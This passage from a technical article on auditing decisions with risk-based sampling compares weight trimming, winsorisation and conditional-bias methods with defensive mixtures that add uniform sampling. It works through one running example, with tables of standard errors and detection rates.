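When errors are rare, the search has little data for choosing a cap. If the low-risk reviews find no errors, every cap above 5.3 gives the same estimate and the same estimated variance, so there is no basis for choosing among them. If they find one error, the untrimmed estimate is 2.9%, which the search uses as the true rate even though it is more than twice the actual one. The cap that minimizes the estimated variance plus the squared gap between the capped and untrimmed estimates is then 950, about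 half the weight of the review that found the error, and it gives an estimate of about 1.95%.

Ionides (2008), in *Truncated Importance Sampling*, corrects the search for the noise in the estimated bias. With b̂ for the estimated bias at a given cap, the estimated total error squared is

b̂² − estimated variance of b̂ + estimated variance of the trimmed estimate.

This is unbiased, and it worked well in the paper's simulations. In an audit with one low-risk error, however, the first two terms cancel, because a single error provides no evidence that the bias differs from zero. The formula then picks the lowest-variance cap, 5.3, and the estimate falls back to 1.0%. The same sample therefore gives 1.95% or 1.0%, depending on which version of the search the auditor uses.

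Ionides also offers a rule that needs no search, setting the cap at the mean weight times the square root of the number of draws. As the sample grows, the cap rises and few weights exceed it, so the bias shrinks toward zero. The variance does too, because the cap grows more slowly than the number of draws. In a test with 1,000 draws from a distribution that was too narrow, this rule came close to the best possible cap.

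When the tail index k is above 0.5, the best cap grows in proportion to the sample size raised to the power k. Heavier tails therefore need looser caps, which Ionides finds slightly strange. A heavier tail contains more of the total, so cutting it creates more bias.

In the running example, the square-root rule sets a cap of about 3,160. The largest weight is below that, so the rule trims nothing. That weight is 19 times the mean, and the rule would trim it only if the audit had fewer than 361 reviews. The rule prevents estimates from becoming unstable as simulations grow, but an audit can be very unstable even when no weight reaches the cap.

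*Tail stabilization of importance sampling etimators* describes a version of capping that fixes the number of weights, M, instead of the cap, and lowers the M largest weights to the value of the Mth largest. In the concentrated design, this changes nothing until M reaches 51, when it lowers every low-risk weight to 5.3.

*Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) studies how to learn decision rules from past data, and chooses the cap by minimising the estimated mean squared error. It proves a bound on how far the learned rule can fall short of the best one, in which the effect of the bias grows with the share of weights above the cap. An auditor shouldn't judge a cap by this share alone, because in the concentrated design only 5% of reviews have weights above the cap, but they represent 95% of the decisions.

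### Limiting influence instead of weight

A large weight does little harm if the value it multiplies is small. Winsorisation therefore limits the product of weight and value. *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) defines a version that replaces any product above M with M and any below −M with −M, and proves that lowering M reduces the variance and increases the bias. Limiting the product rather than the weight alone can make a big difference in a business survey, because a small firm with a large weight may contribute no more to the estimate than a large firm with a weight of one.

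In a decision audit, winsorising the products at 300 gives exactly the same estimate as trimming the weights at 300 and dividing by N, because each product is either the full weight or zero.

The conditional bias of a reviewed decision is the average error of the estimate over all the samples that include it. *Conditional bias robust estimation of the total of curve data by sampling* (2018), which estimates total electricity use from household load curves, interprets it as that unit's contribution to the sampling error. For a simple random sample within each group, it is very nearly

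(N_g/n_g − 1) × (yᵢ − p_g),

with N_g, n_g and p_g again standing for a group's decisions, reviews and error rate. A wrong low-risk decision has a conditional bias of 1,899 × 0.998, or about 1,895 errors, so audits that happen to include it overestimate the error rate by 1.9 points on average. A correct low-risk decision has a conditional bias of −3.8 errors, and a wrong high-risk one about 3.4.

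The auditor has to estimate these figures from the sample's error rates. *Efficient multiply robust imputation in the presence of influential units in surveys* (2020) describes an estimator that adjusts the total to minimize the largest estimated conditional bias. The adjustment subtracts the midpoint between the highest and lowest conditional biases in the sample. If the audit finds one low-risk error, these biases are about 1,899 and −39, so the estimate falls by 930 errors, from 2.9% to about 1.97%. If it finds none, the estimate falls by about one error.

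Over repeated audits of the running example, this method has a bias of −0.09 points and a total error of about 0.36. It therefore removes less error than the cap of 300 but hides fewer low-risk errors, and the auditor doesn't need to choose a cap. But it can't help when the reviewers find no low-risk errors, because the estimated conditional biases in that group are then all zero.

Pareto smoothing reuses the curve that Vehtari and colleagues fit to the largest weights to estimate the tail index. It replaces each of those weights with the value the curve predicts for its rank, capped at the largest original weight. Smoothing usually adds less bias than truncation because it keeps some of the differences between the extreme weights, while truncation lowers them all to the same value. In one demonstration by Vehtari and colleagues, the weights had infinite variance and the untreated estimates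 still made big jumps after 100,000 draws. Both truncation and smoothing made the estimates steadier.

With continuous risk scores, Pareto smoothing could be a reasonable alternative to a cap. In the running example, though, the 50 low-risk reviews have identical weights, so they have no natural order. Pareto smoothing would still give them different weights, and the estimate would depend on which rank the software arbitrarily assigned to the review that found an error.

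### What simulations and official surveys show

Potter and Zheng, in *Methods and Issues in Trimming Extreme Weights in Sample Surveys*, tested four trimming rules on a population whose true values they knew. They drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 US census tracts, with larger tracts more likely to be selected. The largest weight in a sample averaged 526, but in one sample it reached 12,864. They compared estimates for five variables with and without trimming.

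The effect of trimming depended on how each variable was correlated with the weights. For the number of unemployed people (correlation 0.12), trimming reduced the mean squared error by 7% to 10%. For the number of people aged 45 to 64 (correlation −0.67), trimming increased it by 203% to 299%. The share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value fell from 94.7% to between 83% and 90%, although the average bias was less than 1%.

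Trimming did so much harm in the second case because the untrimmed estimate was already very precise. A tract with few residents has a large weight but also few people aged 45 to 64, so the product of the weight and the count is similar from tract to tract. Cutting the largest weights therefore adds bias and removes almost no variance.

Errors in a decision audit are also negatively correlated with the weights, but trimming can still reduce the mean squared error rather than triple it. In the running example, the correlation within the sample is only about −0.11. More importantly, a wrong low-risk decision counts as a full error, so its value can't offset its weight as a small tract's population does. Potter and Zheng recommend testing a trimming rule on existing or historical data before using it, especially in surveys where the weights and outcomes may be strongly related.

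Trimming often makes little difference in official surveys. Van de Kerckhove and colleagues recalculated the average numeracy score in 11 PIAAC countries with no trimming and with three different trimming rules. Trimming changed the average by less than 0.1, on a score of around 250, and the standard error by less than 5%. When they estimated bias, they treated the untrimmed result as correct.

These results provide little evidence about extreme weights. The coefficient of variation of the weights was at most 66% in the PIAAC comparison, compared with 413% in the concentrated design. No rule removed more than 1.7% of the total weight, whereas the cap of 300 removes 80%. The comparison also left out three countries where the organisers had not applied the standard PIAAC rule, because the weights varied so much that it would have trimmed a large share of cases.

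Some agencies justify trimming on general grounds. *Trimming of School Base Weights*, from NCES, the US education statistics agency, states that "it is presumed" that trimming reduces variance enough to outweigh the bias it adds. This may be safe to assume when trimming affects a few schools, but an audit with weights of 1,900 would need evidence for it.

The exact cap can matter little. *Beyond IPS* (2026) simulated an advertising system and used weights to predict the results of a new selection policy from data collected under an old one. Caps of 10, 20 and 100 gave errors within 0.52 percentage points of each other. When the effective sample size was 20% to 40% of the actual size, weighting with any of these caps gave errors 4.1 to 8.2 points lower than no weighting. A cap of 1 would remove all the extra weight given to underrepresented cases.

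In those units, where the mean weight is 1, the largest weight in the concentrated design is 19. Caps of 20 and 100 wouldn't change it, and a cap of 10 would cut it roughly in half. The effective sample size is only 5.5% of the actual one. So the study suggests that the exact value of a loose cap doesn't matter much, but it doesn't show that a cap of 300, which is 3 in those units, would be harmless.

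### When the risk model has failed

The bias from trimming grows with the number of errors among decisions rated low risk. So it is small when the risk model works well and large when it has failed, which is when the organisation most needs an accurate audit. In the next table, the cap is still 300 and the high-risk error rate is still 20%.

| Low-risk error rate | True overall rate | Average trimmed estimate | Total error without cap (points) | Total error with cap (points) |
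|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.05% | 1.01% | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 0.2% | 1.19% | 1.03% | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| 1% | 1.95% | 1.15% | 1.34 | 0.83 |
| 2.7% | 3.57% | 1.41% | 2.18 | 2.19 |
| 5.8% | 6.51% | 1.87% | 3.14 | 4.67 |

If the low-risk error rate rises from 0.2% to 1%, the true rate rises by 0.76 points but the trimmed estimate rises by only 0.12 on average. Trimming still has the lower total error, 0.83 points compared with 1.34 without trimming, and its total error stays lower until about 2.7% of low-risk decisions are wrong. At that point the trimmed estimate averages 1.4%, while the true rate is nearly 3.6%.

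Lower total error is therefore not a sufficient reason to trim. By that measure, an audit that is far too high one year and slightly too low in most others is worse than one that is too low every year. But an organisation checking whether its decisions are safe may prefer the first audit, because it might reveal the problem. Trimming also always biases the audit in the organisation's favour.

Trimming also makes the margins of error less reliable. When 1% of low-risk decisions are wrong, about 40% of audits find at least one such error, and in those audits the usual 95% interval is so wide that it contains the true rate. Trimming at 300 makes the interval much narrower, and it then contains the true rate in only about 15% of all audits.

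*Comparison of the conditional bias and Kokic and Bell methods* simulates what can happen when a cap comes from outdated data. The simulations calculate a winsorisation limit on one artificial population and apply it to samples from another, 1,000 times for each scenario. When 1% of units were influential in both populations, winsorisation reduced the mean squared error to a median of 50% of the untreated figure, compared with 62% for the conditional bias method.

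When influential units made up 1% of the first population but 10% of the second, winsorisation had a typical bias of about −14%. It increased the mean squared error in more than a quarter of the runs, and in the worst run the error was more than five times what it was without treatment. The conditional bias method had a typical bias of about −5% and reduced the error in every run, probably because it uses the current sample instead of a limit set from old data. An organisation could face the same problem if its risk scores have become less accurate since the last audit.

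An organisation could publish the trimmed and untrimmed estimates together. With a cap of 300, they differ by 1.6 points for each low-risk error found, so readers would see how much the cap had removed. This is better than publishing the trimmed figure alone, but if 1% of low-risk decisions were wrong, about 60% of audits would find none of these errors, and both estimates would be about 1.0%. The organisation would also need to publish an upper limit that allows for unseen errors.

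Another safeguard is to fix the cap before the reviews begin. Otherwise people are likely to trim weights only when a result looks too high. *Outliers & Influential Observations in Sample Surveys* (Gambino, 1985) describes a case at Statistics Canada. The agency's 1984 farm survey seemed to overestimate the number of pigs, so subject-matter experts picked at most two influential farms in each of four provinces, and Gambino tried reducing their weights.

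One farm in Quebec accounted for 19% of the province's estimated 3.93 million pigs. Giving it a weight suited to a larger class of farm reduced the estimate to 3.18 million, which was closer to the published figure of 3.41 million but too low, and Gambino considered neither estimate acceptable. In the other provinces, the treatment also brought the estimates closer to the published figures. But the experts had already judged the original estimates too high, so almost any reduction of the right size would have looked like an improvement. The exercise doesn't show how well the method would work in a year when the estimate was too low.

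In an audit, trimming the weights after seeing the results would matter only if the reviewers had found a low-risk error, and it would always make the error rate look lower. Fixing the cap in advance prevents this selective use but does not remove the bias. An organisation that adopts a cap should therefore calculate in advance how much error the cap would hide at several possible low-risk error rates, including embarrassing ones.

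If the auditor corrects for the cap's bias with an unbiased estimate of it, all the variance that the cap removed comes back. For each low-risk error found, the correction adds back 1,600 errors, which restores the original weight of 1,900.

Capping may also be unnecessary if the selection rule already prevents very large weights. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested caps of 5, 10 and 50 on datasets with known answers, where a minimum selection probability kept every weight at or below 50. The median change in error was zero to four decimal places at every cap, and a cap of 10 helped in at most a quarter of the test settings. The paper recommends capping only where nothing else limits the weights. Errors tended to be larger when the maximum weight was larger, but the underlying problem was that the data contained too few of the cases that mattered,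 and capping could not add more of them.

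## How does adding uniform sampling put a limit on the weights?

An auditor can limit the weights in advance by ensuring that no decision's chance of review is too small. Defensive mixture sampling does this by assigning a share λ of the reviews to uniform sampling and the rest to the risk-based rule. With λ at 30% in the running example, the largest weight falls from 1,900 to 297, and the standard error falls from 0.60 to 0.25 percentage points. Unlike a cap, the mixture adds no bias, but reviewers catch about 137 errors instead of 190.

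### The mixed probabilities

The idea comes from computer simulation. A 1983 simulation guide called importance sampling risky for problems with many variables, because there was no practical way to guard against a badly chosen distribution. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed drawing part of the sample from the original distribution, which the results are supposed to describe.

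In an audit of decisions, every decision counts once, so the original distribution is a uniform one. (Pinterest's estimate counts views instead of posts, so the equivalent there would be to select posts in proportion to their views.) Write rᵢ for the inclusion probability that the risk-based rule would give decision i if it had all n reviews. The mixed probability is

πᵢ = λ × n/N + (1 − λ) × rᵢ.

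These probabilities add up to n, so the mixture uses exactly the same number of reviews. Neither term can be negative, which means that πᵢ is at least λn/N. Therefore

wᵢ = 1/πᵢ ≤ N/(λn).

With λ = 0.3, the limit in the running example is 100,000/300, or 333. It doesn't depend on the risk scores and holds even for a decision that the risk-based rule would never select. One error can therefore add at most 1/(λn), or 0.33 percentage points, to the estimated error rate, however many decisions the organisation makes.

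The risk-based part of the mixture can be any rule. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), a paper on checking datasets for wrong labels, mixes uniform sampling with Neyman allocation and also uses a default share of 0.3. In the running example, that mixture would have a standard error of 0.199 points, compared with 0.195 for Neyman allocation alone. Uniform sampling reduces precision very little there because Neyman allocation already gives low-risk decisions most of the reviews.

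### A 30% uniform share in the running example

Mixing 30% uniform sampling into the concentrated design gives a high-risk decision a 13.6% chance of being reviewed (0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.19) and a low-risk one about a 0.34% chance. The sample then has 680 high-risk decisions and 320 low-risk ones. The low-risk weight of 297 is a little below the limit because the risk-based rule also selects a few low-risk decisions. The high-risk weight rises from 5.3 to 7.4.

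The table compares this design with the others. Total error is in percentage points, and for the three designs without a cap it equals the standard error.

| Design | Largest weight | Errors caught | Total error if 0.2% of low-risk decisions are wrong | Total error if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 1,900 | 190 | 0.60 | 1.34 |
| Concentrated, capped at 300 | 300 | 190 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
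| Mixture, λ = 0.3 | 297 | 137 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Uniform | 100 | 12 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

The mixture and the cap of 300 have almost the same largest weight, but their estimates differ greatly when the risk model fails. If 1% of low-risk decisions are wrong, the mixture's estimates average the true rate of 1.95%, while the capped estimates average 1.15%. With the cap, 50 low-risk reviews represent only 15,000 of the 95,000 low-risk decisions, whereas the mixture reviews 320, enough to represent all 95,000. At that error rate, 96% of audits with the mixture find at least one low-risk error, compared with about 40% under the concentrated design.

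The mixture has a smaller standard error than uniform sampling when fewer than about 0.5% of low-risk decisions are wrong. Above that rate, uniform sampling is more precise, but an organisation might still prefer the mixture because it catches far more errors.

When 0.2% of low-risk decisions are wrong, 53% of audits with the mixture still find no low-risk errors, and their confidence intervals are too narrow. The usual 95% interval contains the true rate in only about 60% of audits, up from 19.7% under the concentrated design. When an audit finds no low-risk errors, the exact upper limit on the low-risk error rate is 0.93%, compared with 5.8% under the concentrated design.

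### A limit on the variance

Limiting the weights also limits the variance. For the ratio estimator, Hesterberg proves that the variance in large samples is at most 1/λ times that of uniform sampling. The audit version of the proof is short. Write p for the true error rate, and suppose that the system makes a separate random choice for each decision. In large samples, the variance of the ratio estimator is approximately

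(1/N²) × Σ (yᵢ − p)² × (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ, with the sum running over all decisions.

The fraction (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ is smaller than the weight, which is at most N/(λn). The squared deviations (yᵢ − p)² add up to Np(1 − p). Substituting both gives

Var(ratio) ≤ (1/N²) × N/(λn) × Np(1 − p) = (1/λ) × p(1 − p)/n.

A uniform sample of n decisions has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, which completes the proof. The limit also equals the variance of a uniform sample of λn decisions, so at worst the auditor's estimate is about as precise as it would be without the risk-based reviews.

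With λ = 0.3, the standard error can be at most 1.83 times that of uniform sampling, or 0.63 points in the running example. The actual figure of 0.25 is far below this because most of the errors are where the risk scores predict. If all 1,190 errors were in the low-risk group, the standard error would be 0.59.

For the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, yᵢ takes the place of yᵢ − p in the variance formula, and the squares add up to Np instead of Np(1 − p). The limit becomes

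Var(HT) ≤ p/(λn),

which is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − p). At an error rate of 1.19%, that factor is 1.012, so almost nothing changes. If half of all decisions were wrong, the limit would double. He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, give a slightly tighter version for independent draws, in which n times the variance is at most

(1/λ) × [p(1 − p) + (1 − λ)p²].

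The additional term, (1 − λ)p², is less than 1% of p(1 − p) in the running example.

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator works well for rare errors because correct decisions add nothing to its sum, however large their weights are. If the auditor selects each decision for review independently, using the estimator for the share of correct decisions would give a poor estimate, with a standard error of 5.3 percentage points, because the number of low-risk reviews varies by chance. The auditor should instead estimate the error rate, which has a standard error of 0.25 points, and subtract it from 100%. If the design fixes the number of reviews in each group, both methods give the same answer.

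### Hesterberg's simulations

Hesterberg tested the mixture by estimating two known properties of a standard normal distribution, the mean and the 1% chance of a value above 2.326. Each estimate used only 40 draws. The targeted distribution was centred on 2.326, which makes the rare event common but is bad for estimating the mean. The table gives the mean squared error over 2,000 repeats, with the error in the rare event's probability measured in squared percentage points.

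| Share drawn from the original distribution | Rare event, Horvitz-Thompson | Rare event, ratio estimator | Mean, Horvitz-Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.068 | 4.14 | 16.4 |
| 10% | 0.075 | 0.24 | 0.096 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.031 |
| All | 2.475 | 2.475 | 0.025 |

Mixing in 10% raised the error for the rare event by about a tenth but reduced the error for the mean by a factor of about 170. Mixing reduced the ratio estimator's error even for the rare event. Without mixing, it did worse than plain random sampling, because it depends on the weights of all the draws, not just those where the event occurred.

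The two tasks have a rough parallel in audits. The rare event corresponds to the errors that the risk scores were built to find, and the mean to anything else the organisation might want to learn from the same reviews, such as the average delay in reaching a decision. A sample designed only to find those errors can be useless for estimating the other quantities. The parallel is imperfect because the concentrated design also estimates the overall error rate badly.

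The method grew out of a practical problem at a large electricity company in the western United States. The company held about $200 million worth of oil for winters when its other sources fell short, and wanted to know how much to store. In the simplified model that Hesterberg reports, shortages had a probability of about 0.3%, so plain simulation would have needed a huge number of runs.

Hesterberg drew half the runs from the original distribution and half from one that made shortages more likely. This mixture was about 25 times as efficient as plain simulation for estimating the average cost of shortages. A version with seven targeted distributions was about 200 times as efficient. With suitably normalised weights, both mixtures estimated the other quantities roughly as well as plain simulation did. Without the mixture, the unnormalised estimator would have done 3,000 times worse on those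 quantities.

### Drawing the sample

A system can calculate πᵢ for each decision as it arrives and select it for audit with that probability. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) uses this method to choose which cases people should label after a model has predicted the answers. It adds uniform sampling because a model's estimated uncertainty can be close to zero even when its prediction is badly wrong.

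The drawback is that the number of reviews of each kind varies by chance. Hesterberg therefore recommends fixing how many draws come from each part of the mixture. In the oil model, this made the unnormalised estimator four times as efficient for one quantity and 1.3 times as efficient for another. *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) gives the same advice. Fixing the numbers matters little in the running example, where the standard error is 0.250 points with separate random choices and 0.247 with fixed numbers in each group.

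An organisation could also draw two samples separately, 300 decisions uniformly and 700 by the risk-based rule. This may be the easiest option to add to an existing audit, and the uniform sample can also serve as a simple check. About two decisions would turn up in both samples. If aᵢ and bᵢ are a decision's chances of selection in the two draws, its combined inclusion probability is

πᵢ = 1 − (1 − aᵢ)(1 − bᵢ).

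This is slightly less than the sum of the two chances but never less than aᵢ, so the limit of 333 still applies.

### Why pooling beats separate estimates

An auditor with two samples could estimate the error rate from the uniform one alone and use the other only to catch errors. As in the simulated tax audits, this estimate would be unbiased but would ignore most of the reviews. The next table compares how well different estimates from the same 1,000 reviews would do in the running example.

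| Estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Uniform part only (300 reviews) | 0.63 |
| Risk-based part only (700 reviews) | 0.72 |
| Average of the two, in proportion to their reviews | 0.54 |
| Best possible average of the two | 0.47 |
| Pooled, with the combined probability | 0.25 |

Pooling treats all the reviews as one sample and weights each by the inverse of its combined inclusion probability, whichever part selected it. It works so well because each part supplies many of the reviews that the other lacks. The uniform part contains only about 15 high-risk reviews, so each high-risk error it finds counts as 333 errors. The risk-based part contains only 35 low-risk reviews, so each low-risk error it finds counts as about 2,700. In the pooled sample, a high-risk error counts as 7.4 and a low-risk error as 297.

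Uniform sampling limits the weights only if the auditor calculates them from the combined probability. If the auditor instead averages separate estimates from the uniform and risk-based parts, in proportion to the number of reviews in each, a low-risk error from the risk-based part still adds 0.7 × 2,714, or 1,900, to the estimated number of errors. This is the same as its weight in the concentrated design. *Generalized Multiple Importance Sampling* (2015) lists several ways to weight draws from more than one distribution. One uses only the distribution that produced each draw, so the extreme weights would remain despite the uniform reviews.

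Pooling isn't just better in this example. *Improving Population Monte Carlo* (2016) proves that with fixed numbers of draws, pooled weights never give a higher variance than separate weights, or than random draws from the mixture. Another result comes from *Multiple Importance Sampling*, a chapter of Eric Veach's 1997 thesis on computer graphics. As He and Owen explain, other unbiased ways of combining the samples with weighting functions can have a lower variance than pooling by at most

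(1/m − 1/n) × p²,

where m is the size of the smaller sample. In the running example, this is only about 5% of the variance, so a cleverer weighting scheme would hardly be worth the trouble.

A long-running US survey of people born in the early 1980s also pools two samples, a general one and an extra one from groups its designers wanted to cover more heavily. According to NLS's *Sample Weights & Design Effects*, a person's weight doesn't depend on which sample they came from, which makes the weights less variable and the estimates more efficient.

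To pool the reviews, the auditor needs the risk-based probability of every reviewed decision, including those that the uniform part selected. The organisation must therefore save the scores and the selection rule used in the draw. If it hasn't kept them, the uniform part alone still gives an unbiased estimate, with a standard error of 0.63 points. Using only the uniform part might be the best available choice for an organisation whose risk-based reviews depend partly on staff judgement.

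### Floors and other ways to raise low probabilities

The auditor can set a floor instead of mixing, by raising every inclusion probability below a chosen minimum to that minimum and scaling down the others to stay within the budget. A floor at λn/N gives the same limits on the weights and the variance as the mixture, because both proofs above rely only on the minimum probability.

A floor reaches a given weight limit with fewer low-risk reviews than the mixture does, because the mixture adds the same uniform probability to every decision, including those whose risk-based probability is already high enough. To keep every weight at or below 333 in the running example, a floor needs 285 low-risk reviews, while the mixture uses 320. The floor leaves 715 reviews for high-risk decisions, so reviewers catch about 144 errors instead of 137, but the standard error is 0.26 points instead of 0.25.

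The mixture is easier to run than a floor, however. Raising low probabilities to a floor means scaling down the others, which can push some of them below it, so the auditor may have to repeat the adjustment. The mixture avoids this and keeps differences between low scores that a floor would erase. With only two groups, the choice makes no real difference, because any mixture of the concentrated design with uniform sampling is also a floor at some level.

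Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, compare the ordinary mixture with a geometric one, which multiplies powers of the probabilities instead of adding shares of them:

πᵢ proportional to rᵢ^(1 − λ) × (n/N)^λ.

The geometric version gave the most precise estimates of the three they tried on survey data about approval of a presidential candidate's messaging, and they recommend it as a default. But it doesn't limit the weights, because when rᵢ is zero, πᵢ is zero too unless λ is 1. In the running example, with λ = 0.3, the largest weight would be about 403, above the ordinary mixture's guaranteed limit, and the standard error would be 0.28 points. The ordinary mixture looks safer for an audit where the main concern is a risk score that is wrongly close to zero.

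*Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) uses the ordinary mixture but calls it "trimming", the term Henderson and colleagues use for their minimum. Its parameter τ is the share given to the risk-based rule, not to uniform sampling. An auditor who mistook a τ of 0.9 for the uniform share would sample almost uniformly.

### Control variates

Mixing makes sampling less efficient when the risk-based rule is very good, because a worse rule then chooses some of the reviews. Li, Tan and Chen (2013), in *Two-Stage Importance Sampling With Mixture Proposals*, describe this loss as the premium for insurance. They cite work by Art Owen and Yi Zhou showing that a mixture can be several orders of magnitude less efficient than a nearly perfect targeted distribution.

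Owen and Zhou's remedy uses control variates, which are quantities whose true totals are known in advance. An auditor knows the risk-based probability rᵢ of every decision, and these probabilities add up to n. If the weighted sample gives a total above n, it has by chance overrepresented decisions with high rᵢ, and the auditor can correct the estimated error rate. A regression on the sample determines the size of the correction.

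With the best possible correction, the variance is no higher than it would be with any one part of the mixture alone, using only the draws that part received. He and Owen prove this by finding, for each part, a correction that does at least as well as that part alone. The best correction must do at least as well as the one they find. This guarantee covers both the risk-based and uniform parts, and it removes the additional p² term from the limit for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator.

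He and Owen found that the gains from control variates varied in practice. In a simulation of very rare events with 109 distributions, control variates reduced the variance by about 6% when all the distributions had equal shares, and by less than 1% after they optimised the shares. In their other example, the variance fell by about half with equal shares and by 14% with optimised ones. They note that control variates can sometimes improve results enormously, as in one of Owen and Zhou's examples.

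In the running example, control variates would not improve an audit with a fixed number of reviews in each group, because the weighted total of the risk-based probabilities would always be exactly 1,000, leaving nothing to correct. With separate random choices, they would reduce the standard error from 0.250 to about 0.247 points. Large gains are also unlikely in most decision audits, because the risk-based rule can't come close to zero variance when outcomes are yes or no.

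### When the limit is too loose

Yu, Lu and Li (2018), in *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction*, criticize the defensive mixture because its variance can be finite but still far too large, and because its performance depends heavily on λ. One of their tests used a targeted distribution that fitted the problem very well except at the edges, where the weights had no upper limit. The table gives the mean squared error multiplied by the number of draws, which should stay roughly constant if the method is stable.

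| Method | 10,000 draws | 160,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted distribution only | 0.144 | 8.628 |
| 10% from the original distribution | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| 50% from the original distribution | 0.320 | 0.330 |

Both mixtures prevented very large errors, but with 10,000 draws the one with the larger share had about ten times the error of the other and did worse than no mixture. Yu and colleagues' own method sets every weight above a threshold to zero, and its error stayed below 0.0003. It assumes that cases with large weights contribute little to the answer, as they did in this test, but an audit can't assume that about its low-risk decisions.

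Their second test estimated the chance of extreme losses on a portfolio of 1,000 borrowers, which was about 3.5 in a million. Using a mixture appeared to roughly double the typical error, from 3.2 in a million with the targeted distribution alone to 6.2 with a 10% mixture and 6.8 with a 50% one.

That can't be the true effect of the 10% mixture. Every outcome keeps at least 90% of its density under the targeted distribution, so no weight can rise by more than a ninth, and the standard error can rise by only about 5%. Most likely, the 2,000 repeats missed some very rare draws with enormous weights, which made the targeted distribution look more precise than it was. Even so, the typical error with the mixture was larger than the probability being estimated, which supports the basic criticism.

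The limit is useful only if a large enough share of the sample is drawn uniformly. If λ were 1% in the running example, the guaranteed limit would be 10,000, about five times the largest weight in the concentrated design. The actual largest weight would fall only from 1,900 to about 1,600.

Mixing also helps less when the risk-based rule already avoids very small probabilities. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) tested a new rule for choosing which cases people label against a rule based on the model's uncertainty. The uncertainty rule often benefited from a lot of uniform sampling, while the new rule was stable with little of it.

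Risk-based rules usually come from models trained on past data, so they contain errors. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) derives a variance bound for this situation. One part of the bound is the error in the learned distribution divided by the defensive share λ, and another part, λ/(1 − λ), rises with λ. An inaccurate rule therefore needs more uniform sampling than an accurate one.

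## How large should the uniform share be?

In the running example, the standard error is lowest with a uniform share of about 70%. But a 30% share achieves nearly nine-tenths of that improvement, and reviewers catch twice as many errors as at 70%. The best share depends on the low-risk error rate, which the organisation doesn't know. It can estimate the rate from a pilot, but pilots often find no low-risk errors. A safer approach is to choose the lowest low-risk error rate that the audit must detect, and make the share large enough to detect it.

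### The curve in the running example

With fixed numbers of reviews in each group, a uniform share of λ gives 50 + 900λ reviews to low-risk decisions and the rest to high-risk ones. The last column of the table shows the low-risk error rate at which 95% of audits would find at least one low-risk error.

| λ | Low-risk reviews | Errors caught | Standard error if 0.2% of low-risk decisions are wrong (points) | Standard error if 1% are wrong (points) | Low-risk rate found in 95% of audits |
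|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 190 | 0.603 | 1.34 | 5.8% |
| 0.1 | 140 | 172 | 0.364 | 0.80 | 2.1% |
| 0.3 | 320 | 137 | 0.247 | 0.53 | 0.93% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 101 | 0.207 | 0.43 | 0.60% |
| 0.7 | 680 | 65 | 0.195 | 0.38 | 0.44% |
| 1 | 950 | 12 | 0.313 | 0.42 | 0.31% |

Every ten points of uniform share cost about 18 caught errors. The first ten points lower the standard error by 0.24 points, while the twenty points between 0.5 and 0.7 lower it by only 0.01. Above 0.7 the standard error rises again, because the high-risk group then gets too few reviews. At 0.7 the mixture has 320 high-risk and 680 low-risk reviews, the same allocation as the square-root rule. (Fixing the numbers in each group is also why the last row shows 0.313 points instead of the 0.34 of a simple random sample.)

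If 1% of low-risk decisions are wrong, all the standard errors are higher and the lowest point of the curve moves to a share of 0.86. If only 0.02% are wrong, it moves to 0.39. A fiftyfold increase in the error rate roughly doubles the best share. The curve is flat around its lowest point. At the original rate of 0.2%, any share between 0.4 and 0.9 gives a standard error within 15% of the minimum, so an auditor who only wanted to measure the error rate would not need to choose λ precisely. The choice is harder for an organisation that also wants to catch errors, because the number caught keeps falling as the share rises across this range.

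### A rule of thumb

Hesterberg generally used a share between 0.1 and 0.5 and found that results weren't very sensitive to the choice unless it was close to zero. The same pattern appears in the running example, where a share of 0.01 lowers the standard error only from 0.60 to 0.56 points, while any share in Hesterberg's range lowers it to between 0.36 and 0.21.

He recommends a larger share when the targeted distribution fits the problem poorly, when the analyst uses the same sample to answer many different questions, or when the analyst uses the ratio estimator. A smaller share suits a simulation used mainly to estimate one small probability with the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. In an audit of rare errors, the concentrated design fits the measurement task badly, which favours a large share, even though the audit otherwise looks like the simulation case, which favours a small one.

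Two worst-case limits on the standard error help explain the range. The standard error is at most 1/√λ times that of uniform sampling, as already derived. It is also at most about 1/√(1 − λ) times that of the risk-based rule alone, because every decision's chance of review is at least 1 − λ times what that rule would give it. When λ is 0.1, the standard error could be as much as 3.2 times that of uniform sampling, but only about 1.05 times that of the risk-based rule. The two limits are 1.83 and 1.20 times when λ is 0.3, and both are 1.41 times when λ is 0.5.

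He and Owen prove a version of these limits in which each part of the mixture can itself be a mixture, if the analyst uses the best control-variate correction. The result applies to an organisation with several risk-based rules, such as one for fraud and another for complaints. If the organisation gave a tenth of its reviews to uniform sampling, it would lose at most about 5% in precision compared with the best combination of its other rules.

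These limits describe worst cases, and neither depends on the actual error rates. They help rule out extreme shares but give an auditor little reason to prefer 0.2 to 0.4.

### Estimating the best share from a pilot

An auditor can use one sample to predict how precise a different design would be. Hesterberg suggests doing this with a trial study or the first part of the main sample, and then choosing the λ with the lowest predicted variance. For an audit with separate random choices, the variance depends on the sum of the weights, less one each, over all wrong decisions. The errors found in the pilot can stand in for that sum. Write wᵢ for a decision's weight in the pilot and wᵢ(λ) for the weight it would have in a mixture with share λ. Then

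Predicted variance at λ = (1/N²) × Σ wᵢ × yᵢ × (wᵢ(λ) − 1), with the sum running over the pilot's reviews.

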